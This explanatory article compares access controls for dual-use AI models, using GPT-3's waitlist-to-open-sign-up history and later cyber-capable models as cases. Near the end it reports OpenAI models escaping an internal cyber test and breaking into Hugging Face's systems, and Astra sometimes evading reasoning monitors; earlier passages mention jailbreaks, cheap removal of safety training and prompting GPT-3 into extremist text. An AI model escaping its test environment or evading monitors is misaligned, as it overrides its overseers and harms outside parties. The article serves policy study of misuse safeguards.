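# Access controls for dual-use AI tools: waitlists, hosted APIs, content filters and usage monitoring compared

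## Dual-use models and the four kinds of control

A dual-use AI model has useful abilities that people can also use to do serious harm. Its developer uses access controls to try to limit that harm while still letting people use the model. The developer can admit some users and turn away others, keep the model on its own computers, block certain requests, and watch how people use it. OpenAI did all four with GPT-3, a language model that it opened in 2020 to people on a waitlist. Developers now apply the same controls to far more capable systems, some of which can find security flaws that other widely available models miss.

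### What makes a model dual-use

Most software contains flaws, some of which let intruders in. A company that wants to repair these flaws has to find them first, as does an intruder who wants to exploit them. Anthropic uses this example to explain the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, released in June 2026. It wants defenders to be able to scan their own code for vulnerabilities, but the same scan can be the first step of an attack. For riskier work, such as breaking into a system to test it, Anthropic says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which the code doesn't show.

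Biology has the same problem in a more awkward form, since medical researchers sometimes have to make the dangerous thing to defeat it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they hope to protect people from. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

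Developers filter their training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes two limits to this approach. Removing everything with a harmful application would make a model much less useful for medicine and security work, and the model may still piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material. Developers therefore leave much of the ability in place and control access to it. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, treats monitoring and access control as a separate level of protection, on top of whatever the developer does to the model itself.

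How much a dual-use ability matters depends on its uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with their other means. Anthropic illustrates uplift with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed the flaw before any other tool could find it would have given an attacker substantial uplift. Scanners now detect Log4Shell, so a model that finds it today provides none.

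### Why nobody can recall a published model

Training a model produces a large file of numbers called its weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without going through the developer. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The alternative is a hosted API (application programming interface), which keeps the weights on the provider's servers. Users' programs send requests to those servers and receive answers.

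The difference matters most after release. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a host can still monitor use, limit its rate, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The holder can retrain the copy, remove its safeguards and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. Toh and Jain cite researchers who spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The public can therefore learn little about the altered versions in circulation from a developer's safety tests on the original.

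Restricting the download to trusted people helps less than one might expect, because recipients can share the files. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later. Solaiman (2023) reports in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

Hosting a model lets its developer strengthen the safeguards after release, as happened with Fable 5. The model went out of service in June 2026 after a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that it returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If Anthropic had published the weights, every existing copy would have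 kept the weakness.

### Four questions and one request

The four controls determine who may use the model, where it runs, what it will answer and what happens afterwards. A single request shows how they fit together. When OpenAI announced a pilot of trusted access for cybersecurity, it gave "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request whose purpose is hard to tell. Suppose a programmer at a small software firm sends that request to one of Anthropic's models.

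*Who may use the model?* The provider can run a waitlist, which admits applicants in batches with or without checking them, or it can vet people's identity and purpose. Vetting allows trusted access, in which approved users get a stronger model or looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered on two sets of terms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply through a verification programme. The programmer's firm has not applied, so the request goes to Fable. This kind of control assumes that risk depends on the user as well as the model, an idea OpenAI also states. Its weakness is that approved users can later change what they use the model for or share their passwords.

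With a hosted API, the model runs on the provider's servers, so the programmer sends code there and gets an answer back. Hosting alone doesn't block any requests, but it lets the provider enforce the other controls. If the programmer downloaded the model instead, the request would never leave their computer, and they could remove any filter that came with the model.

A content filter controls what a model will answer by automatically applying part of the provider's written usage rules. The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that scores a request or an answer. If the score is too high, the provider can refuse or, as with Fable 5, pass the request to a less capable model. The filter should allow help with a simple or already known software flaw, but catch a search for flaws so obscure that only top experts would normally find them. A programmer who asks in good faith may still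 get the weaker model's answer.

Through usage monitoring, the provider can keep records and look for patterns that no single request reveals. One scan looks like maintenance, but if the same account submits code from forty unrelated companies, someone should investigate. The Frontier Model Forum lists responses that range from ending a session or sending the material to a human reviewer to, in severe cases, notifying law enforcement. A host can also close the account. None of these measures can withhold answers the user has already received.

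Now suppose that the sender is an intruder who has stolen the firm's code and submits it with the same words. A filter that reads only this exchange cannot tell the two people apart. Vetting or the account's history may be the only way to do so, which is the practical reason for using several controls together.

### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* places the release options on a six-level scale. Solaiman wrote it at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Her examples reflect how each developer first released its system.

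| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access in steps, with time between them to study the risks | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Requests from users' own programs, sometimes with limited retraining | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
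| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

A model's place on this range depends largely on where it runs, but who may use it is a separate choice. Solaiman calls access "gated" when the developer selects the users. A developer can gate a hosted service, an API or a download, though a gate on a download is unreliable. Filters and monitoring operate mainly at the hosted and API levels. Staged release fits the range less neatly because it describes a schedule more than a place. GPT-2, for example, began as a staged release and ended up downloadable.

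Both ends of the gradient carry risks. Openness lets outsiders audit a system and build on it, but also makes misuse harder to control. Keeping a system closed leaves a few wealthy companies to decide what the technology does and who benefits. Toh and Jain also object that the gradient describes what a developer releases, but not who should have a given capability. They propose that public bodies sort systems into tiers and set the conditions of access for each.

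### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) sets out a theory for the middle of the range in *Structured Access*. He proposes that developers offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their systems instead of handing the systems over. He begins by observing that a model is both a tool and information, a file that people can copy and inspect. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

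Earlier debate focused on which information to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane thinks that approach fails for dual-use technology because no amount of information enables only the good uses. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they were concerned about offensive output. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot.

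Structured access needs two kinds of control. *Use controls* govern who can use the system, for what and how. Some are built into the software, such as training a model to avoid a topic. Others are procedural. For example, a developer worried about amateur diagnosis can leave the model's medical knowledge intact and refuse customers who want to diagnose patients. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the system or building their own version. They include guarding the weights against theft and limiting the number of queries, since someone who collects enough answers can train a new model on them (distillation). Shevlane counts GPT-3 as an early example of structured access but excludes GPT-2, because OpenAI delayed the release of its larger versions but had no control over the copies it released.

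An obvious objection to these controls is that they give AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane replies that open release does not distribute that power either, because it lets each person use a model as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. He would place structured access under government rules or independent bodies. His reply is sound, but it depends on institutions that still have to be built. In September 2026, Toh and Jain wrote that developers were still assigning their own systems to risk tiers without independent verification.

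### Two kinds of error, and why rare harms make filters look bad

A department store has a gate at its exit that sounds an alarm when someone carries out an unpaid item. An alarm for a customer who has paid is a false positive, and a thief who gets through without setting it off is a false negative. The base rate is the share of thieves among everyone who passes through the gate.

Suppose ten thousand people leave a shop in a day, and ten of them are thieves. The security gate sounds for nine of the thieves and for one in a hundred honest customers, so the guard stops nine thieves and about a hundred honest people. Most of the alarms are false, even though the gate works well, because thieves are rare.

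The same arithmetic applies to filters on AI models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that at launch the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If the true figure was near that, and attackers are as rare as one would expect, most of the affected sessions belonged to honest users. A developer can accept more false positives to get fewer false negatives, and Anthropic did so openly in biology, where it blocked almost every query at first. In August 2026 it retrained the biology filter, and in its own tests the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

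### What to judge the controls by

The first of five outcomes for comparing the controls is harm prevented. It is measured by uplift, the help a tool gives an attacker beyond what is available elsewhere, because blocking an answer that any search engine gives prevents very little harm. The amount of harm prevented also depends on the attacker's skill and resources. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's survey for policymakers, finds no method wholly reliable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing models at the point of use and finds that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, but only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability.

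Controls also reduce honest use, which GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* treats as the other half of the dilemma. This loss is larger than the count of false positives suggests. Anthropic counts a false positive when a filter fires on content outside its intended scope, and it has put virology, toxicology and molecular design inside that scope. If a vaccine researcher's virology question goes to a weaker model, the researcher loses the stronger model's help, but this isn't counted as a false positive because the filter worked as designed.

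Users lose privacy when providers require proof of identity, and lose more when providers read what they write. Ansari notes that monitoring each query affects the user directly, unlike oversight of a training run. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists data retention, price and safeguards among the subjects of feedback from paying customers.

The controls also take resources and can delay a model's release. Classifiers use computing power and slow down answers, human review is slow and hard to expand, and Shevlane concedes that hosting may be too burdensome for an academic laboratory. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

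The last test is whether the developer can undo a mistake. A provider can loosen a filter that is too strict, although researchers will already have lost time. It can also tighten one that is too lax, but it cannot take back the answers already given. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot adjust the filtering on copies already downloaded, which is a reason to demand much stronger evidence of safety before allowing downloads than before offering a hosted trial.

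## The reference case: GPT-3 from waitlist to open sign-up

### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short opening for several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version and released a much smaller one. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce its work, and argued only that holding back would limit how many groups could publish such a model at first, leaving time to discuss the consequences. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

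In May, OpenAI adopted a plan to publish larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and study the effects of each before releasing the next. The version released in February had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). Later versions had 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Selected partners studied the larger versions before their public release.

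The partners' results were mixed. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the version already public scored 6.72, and OpenAI counted that small difference as a reason to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that people could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. The delay was also becoming less useful, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

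When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI (2024) later told the US government that the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to release the weights. This evidence was thin, because OpenAI could not see what anyone did with a downloaded copy. It had come across people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam, but a spammer who kept quiet would have gone unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that it could not be aware of every threat.

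### The private beta of June 2020

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and this time OpenAI did not release the weights. On 11 June 2020 it launched an API in private beta, a trial limited to people it admitted. The first two months were free, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few organisations could have afforded to run the models themselves, so hosting would bring GPT-3 to smaller firms. OpenAI also considered an API "inherently safer" because it could adjust access in response to misuse. Since the first two reasons also favoured an API, the decision is weak evidence of how much OpenAI would have given up for safety alone.

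Anyone could ask to join, but IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* reports that OpenAI manually vetted developers on the waiting list before letting them in. The launch post gave no admission criteria for ordinary developers, though it did describe a separate programme for academics, in which OpenAI started with a very small number of researchers and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. Demand far exceeded supply, and OpenAI (2020) reported in September that the API had received tens of thousands of applications. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

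### What a developer had to do

Developers who got off the waitlist could experiment with GPT-3, but they needed separate approval for each application before it went live. Tingiris (2021), in *Understanding use case guidelines*, warned readers of his GPT-3 handbook that OpenAI decided case by case, so the only way to know whether it would allow an application was to submit it.

On OpenAI's pre-launch form, developers gave a contact's LinkedIn profile, described the application and its users, stated how much text a user could enter and receive, and explained their precautions against misuse. They also supplied a short video of the product in use, which had to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI usually answered within two business days with an approval, a refusal or further questions. That delay was tolerable for an honest developer, but preparing the submission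 took additional work.

The use-case rules depended largely on how open-ended an application was. A spammer can do little with a program that summarises customer complaints, but a program that produces unlimited text from any instruction gives its users nearly the same capabilities as GPT-3 itself. OpenAI therefore favoured designs that kept to one topic, limited the length of text, checked who the users were or had a person review the output. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) shows that the company tightened these rules as cases came in. In February 2021 it clarified that it would not permit tweet and Instagram generators, and two weeks later it added detailed requirements for particular kinds of application.

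OpenAI set rate limits for each developer through quotas counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and it could require developers to limit their own users. These limits were meant to slow down spam, and customers also found them useful for controlling their bills.

The free content filter was a separate model that classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. Developers had to send it GPT-3's answers themselves. It returned a single digit, and if that digit was 2, meaning unsafe, the developer was supposed to withhold the answer. In *Applying the content filter*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a founder without a technical background read the instruction to set the output length to one token and feared that the product could return only one word. The founder wondered whether to ask for an exemption, but the setting applied to the filter's output, not to GPT-3's answer.

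OpenAI set the content filter to err on the side of caution and acknowledged that this produced more false positives. In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output*, Osho described how the filter labelled a list of animals, from bee to coyote, as unsafe. The filter's label for unsafe text was 2, and it came with a confidence level expressed as a logarithm. Developers were supposed to treat a 2 as unsafe only if the confidence was above a cut-off. As Osho understood the rule, the animal list had scored 70.16% against a cut-off of 70.12%. In *Other languages and unsafe completions*, Cosmin described how the filter flagged a harmless Romanian text when Cosmin first tried the system.

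OpenAI monitored traffic for signs of misuse and tested customers' applications for weaknesses. It could end access for harassment, spam, radicalisation, deception or astroturfing (faking grassroots support), or for applications that did too little to restrain their own users. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports more than 300 applications, tens of thousands of developers and an average of 4.5 billion words a day in March 2021. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would have taken 37,500 people. OpenAI could review 300 applications by hand, but it had to leave most of the monitoring to software.

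### AI Dungeon

The worst public failure of these controls began with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game made by the Utah startup Latitude, a customer that OpenAI had advertised. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 using the downloadable GPT-2, and added GPT-3 in July 2020. Players typed what their character did and the model continued the story, which made the application very open-ended. Yet OpenAI did not require Latitude to use its filters, though it required most customers to do so, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

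In April 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some players were generating sexual stories involving children. Players had already noticed in the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and had posted warnings online. OpenAI demanded immediate action, and on 26 April Latitude switched on its own filter.

Players objected to how Latitude enforced the ban, but few objected to the ban itself. The filter blocked innocent stories, most famously ones that mentioned an "8-year-old laptop". Latitude also planned to have staff read flagged stories, including private ones, and admitted in a statement quoted by Vice that it had not told players about the test in advance. Around the same time, a player disclosed a security flaw that had exposed every story in the game. He had downloaded several hundred thousand of them, and 31% of a sample of 188,000 contained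 words suggesting sexually explicit content. Many players who had done nothing forbidden therefore had good reason not to want a stranger reading their stories. Utah Business reported that the game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6.

Some players left for NovelAI, a new service that promised fewer restrictions. It ran on GPT-Neo, an open model that was much smaller than GPT-3 and that OpenAI did not control. NovelAI's chat server grew from zero to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before the service had a product to test.

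Latitude and OpenAI settled the matter in August. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes an arrangement in which Latitude's own models would answer any request that triggered OpenAI's filter, though more slowly and under Latitude's narrower rules. Anthropic later diverted flagged requests in a similar way with Fable 5, but to a weaker model of its own. OpenAI, by contrast, gave up control over the flagged requests in return for keeping them off GPT-3. Players got fewer wrongful blocks, and adult material that broke OpenAI's rules but not Latitude's moved to Latitude's models.

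### Open sign-up, November 2021

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI removed the waitlist for developers in supported countries. OpenAI (2021) attributed this to progress with its safeguards, citing newer models that followed instructions more closely, a question-answering service designed to be more truthful, and the content filter. It also cited its ability to review applications before launch and monitor them afterwards.

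New content guidelines came with the change. Customers could not knowingly generate, or knowingly let others generate, nine categories of content:

- **Hate:** content that promotes hatred based on identity.
- **Harassment:** content meant to threaten or bully an individual.
- **Violence:** content that glorifies violence or celebrates suffering.
- **Self-harm:** content that encourages or depicts suicide, cutting or eating disorders.
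- **Adult:** content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services, with an exception for sex education and wellness.
- **Political:** campaign material and attempts to influence the political process.
- **Spam:** unsolicited bulk content.
- **Deception:** false or misleading content, including fraud and disinformation.
- **Malware:** ransomware, keyloggers, viruses and other harmful software.

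OpenAI banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable use, and it said it intended to allow acceptable use in some categories as the system improved. Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI during the AI Dungeon affair, recalls months of debate in a 2025 essay that ran as DT Next's *Moral hazard*. He says the main worry was how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, at a time when the company lacked the tools to manage erotic use safely. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would allow erotica for verified adults, then dropped the plan in March 2026. According to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026), OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages was wrong more than 10% of the time.

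Once sign-up opened, developers could experiment without waiting, but for almost another year they still needed approval before releasing a product. OpenAI removed the remaining checks in steps.

| Date | What changed for developers |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2021 | OpenAI added the content guidelines |
| 18 November 2021 | The waitlist ended |
| 10 August 2022 | The Moderation endpoint offered a faster, more accurate filter |
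| 25 October 2022 | Developers who followed the rules could launch without waiting for approval |
| 9 November 2022 | Developers no longer had to register their applications |

In March 2023, OpenAI attributed the end of pre-launch review to better automated monitoring. It also told reporters that it had approved the "overwhelming majority" of applications, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*. The high approval rate is weak evidence about whether the review was needed, because even a perfect review would approve nearly all applicants if nearly all were honest. The prospect of review may also have deterred the worst applicants and led others to add safeguards before applying.

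The Moderation endpoint replaced the three levels with classifiers for four kinds of content: sexual, hateful, violent and promoting self-harm. It was free, but OpenAI offered it only for text from its own API. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built it. The company wrote detailed definitions and labelling instructions, checked the quality of the labels, and used active learning, in which the system helps choose the examples that people label next. Active learning helped find rare events that random samples of ordinary traffic would mostly miss.

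The endpoint covers only four of the nine banned categories. Political persuasion, spam and deception often can't be identified from the text alone, so OpenAI still needed to know something about the customer and the pattern of use.

DALL·E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions, went from limited access to open sign-up in about six months, compared with 17 for GPT-3. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) describes a staged release that began in spring 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. OpenAI then admitted 1,000 people a week, and a paid beta in the summer brought in more than a million. When it opened sign-up to everyone on 28 September, more than 1.5 million people were already making over two million images a day. OpenAI said that early use had helped it strengthen its filters and develop new ways to detect misuse. By then it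 also had less to gain from waiting, because Stable Diffusion's weights were already in circulation.

### The misuse people feared and the misuse OpenAI found

The best early evidence on GPT-3's dangers came from the Middlebury centre that had tested GPT-2. OpenAI gave the centre's researchers access through its academic programme. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) compares the effort needed to make each model imitate the manifestos of mass shooters. The researchers had spent 10 to 12 hours training GPT-2 on a large collection of these texts, and everything it wrote afterwards sounded like a manifesto. With GPT-3, they needed only a few examples in the request.

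One of their tests concerned QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly accurate answers to plain questions about it. When the researchers put three slanted question-and-answer pairs before the same questions, it answered as a believer would. They also got it to produce imitation threads from a neo-Nazi forum and antisemitic comments in Russian. They took each example from their first or second attempt to avoid picking only the most striking results.

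The tests show that GPT-3 had made extremist text much easier to produce, but not that the text would radicalise anyone. McGuffie and Newhouse proposed a survey to find out how believable it was, and thought that extremists' distrust of outsiders might weaken its effect. They called the protections on OpenAI's API strong and worried mainly about a copycat model without any.

Eighteen months later, in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Its examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. The company had designed its rules and detection around dangers that researchers had predicted, especially political deception, and had to adapt them to what customers were doing. It had been slower to act where it had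 no clear policy.

OpenAI at first capped the length of GPT-3's answers because past influence operations had used people to write long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot with longer outputs and found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. It came to think that short posts, used to amplify misleading content, might be the greater risk.

The feared propaganda may have appeared without being counted, because OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and a competent political article is much harder to recognise than a racist role-play. VentureBeat noted that a Georgetown University group had used GPT-3 to write misinformation, including tweets and slanted news stories, so the model could produce it. "Hundreds" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many customers OpenAI investigated, how many of the hundreds were serious, or how many it missed. OpenAI said it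 was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, and acknowledged that measuring the social impact of its models was even harder than classifying their output.

### How much harm the controls prevented

Some of the benefit is well established. OpenAI found people misusing GPT-3 and cut them off, which it could not have done with GPT-2. It also learned which misuses were common and changed its rules while the model was in service. The AI Dungeon case, despite its faults, is further evidence, because OpenAI's monitoring found the abuse and OpenAI had the leverage to make Latitude act.

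The waitlist's own contribution is much less clear. It kept the number of users small while OpenAI built its filter and monitoring, which plausibly helped. But it probably also rationed computing capacity. OpenAI did not give this as a reason, but it described the models as very expensive to run, and the publisher Packt, introducing Tingiris's chapter on going live, says that the approval process also helped OpenAI plan its resources. A company short of computing capacity would have needed a queue even for a harmless product, so the length of the waitlist does not show how dangerous GPT-3 was.

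There was also no comparison group. OpenAI applied the waitlist, the review, the filter and the monitoring to much the same customers over the same period, and changed several of them at once. Nobody can say how many of the people still waiting would have misused GPT-3, or which control discouraged those who never applied. The closest thing to an experiment was the output-length pilot, in which OpenAI relaxed one control for a small number of customers, looked at the violations, and found that the control had done little to prevent them. It published no similar test of the waitlist or the pre-launch review.

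The release of other models limited what any of these controls could achieve. EleutherAI, the volunteer research group behind GPT-Neo, released GPT-J in June 2021, a year after the API opened and five months before the waitlist ended. With 6 billion parameters it was far weaker than GPT-3, but it could write passable spam, and people could run it without asking anyone. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, to researchers on request. In July the BigScience collaboration published the weights of BLOOM, which was slightly larger, for anyone to download. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model take up 350 gigabytes, and running it needs a rack of specialised chips. That was feasible for an organisation with money and engineers, but probably not for an ordinary spammer.

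OpenAI's controls therefore delayed well-resourced actors who wanted a model of GPT-3's size by about two years, and those who would accept a cruder one by perhaps only one year. The controls may have done more to prevent casual misuse, because people often won't bother to find, host and learn to run another model. The published record doesn't show how much more. OpenAI could have learned something about this by admitting a random group of applicants with lighter checks and comparing their violations with everyone else's, though it would still have missed whatever the people it cut off went on to do with GPT-J.

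## Deciding how much to restrict a model

OpenAI designed GPT-3's controls around the misuse it expected, then changed them as customers used the model in ways it hadn't expected. Waiting to learn from customers' behavior is more dangerous with a model that can break into computers, so developers now try to measure harmful abilities before release. Deciding how much to restrict a model then takes six steps.

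1. Name the harm precisely enough to test for it. "Cyber misuse" is too vague. The scenarios in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and the disruption of industrial control systems.
2. Measure the ability with the safeguards off, because some attackers will get past them.
3. Estimate the uplift over the other means that attackers have.
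4. Say which attackers matter, since a control that stops a bored teenager may not slow an intelligence agency.
5. Choose the lightest restriction that leaves an acceptable risk. The options run from publishing the weights, through a hosted service with filters, to access for vetted users only or no release at all.
6. Write down what evidence would change the choice. A free model of equal ability would be a reason to loosen the restriction, and a new jailbreak would be a reason to tighten it.

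The third step depends on what counts as "other means". Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of intrusion. Ten would succeed with ordinary tools and no AI, 25 with the best free model, and 30 with the new one. The new model adds 20 successful intrusions if the baseline is a world without AI, but only five if the baseline is the best free model. OpenAI's threshold for biological uplift uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, which tends to give a larger figure. People who favour open release usually prefer to compare a new model with what is already available, which gives a smaller one.

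### Four classes of attacker

The boundaries between these classes are rough, but they separate people who respond very differently to the same control.

| Attacker | Skill, money and patience | What a capable model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Little skill, no budget, gives up within hours | Abilities the person lacks entirely |
| Skilled individual | Professional training, a few thousand dollars, weeks of spare time | Speed, and knowledge outside the person's own field |
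| Organised group | Several specialists, up to millions of dollars, months | Many more targets for the same staff |
| State | Large expert teams, very large budgets, years | A faster supply of scarce expertise, such as unknown software flaws |

Casual users could gain the most relative to what they can already do, but are also the easiest to discourage. OpenAI relies partly on this in biology. It expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries more about persistent probing than about one harmful answer getting through. The argument is weaker in cybersecurity, where an attacker can reuse a single working exploit (a way to take advantage of a flaw) against thousands of machines.

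Restricting a cyber model probably matters most against organised groups. They have the patience to use it well, and a shortage of skilled labour limits how many victims they can attack. The middle of three cyber risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a model that gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing such bottlenecks. Controls on the public service do less against states, which can build their own models or try to steal the weights.

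OpenAI also plans for two dangers that are not in the table: its own employees, and a model that does harm without being asked.

### What High and Critical require

Many developers set capability thresholds in advance, partly to avoid having to devise a standard when a product is ready for release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It addresses severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the framework's two levels are High, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to such harm, and Critical, for those that could open new ones.

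OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from misuse. It must also secure the model against theft, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company.

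A model is Critical if it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can take a broad goal and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In 2025, OpenAI had not decided what those safeguards should be, and it committed to halting further development of any Critical model until it had.

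OpenAI can argue that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient in three ways: users can't extract the dangerous ability, monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or the people with access won't misuse it. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the argument and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. A board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside OpenAI has a vote.

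### How GPT-6 Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI had rated its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. The score is hard to interpret because Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol, and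 it also found and used two zero-days.

The tests closest to the wording of the threshold used real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version of a hardened browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's privileges to full control in less than 12 hours.

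The security lab Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% on the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

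That last finding does not fit easily with a threshold worded in terms of "many hardened real-world critical systems". The organisations may mean different things by "hardened", which could explain part of the difference, and OpenAI's own experts did succeed against two hardened products. OpenAI also treats every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a success counts for more than a failure. On that reasoning the Critical rating was sensible, although two products are limited evidence about "many" systems.

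The Critical rating came after a delay with more than one cause. Earlier in the summer, other OpenAI models had escaped from an internal cyber test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, and monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later.

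Anyone could then use Astra, but not all of its cyber abilities. OpenAI first gave access for advanced security work to a small group of testers, and later to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky. It also ran a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade such monitors when testers instruct it to.

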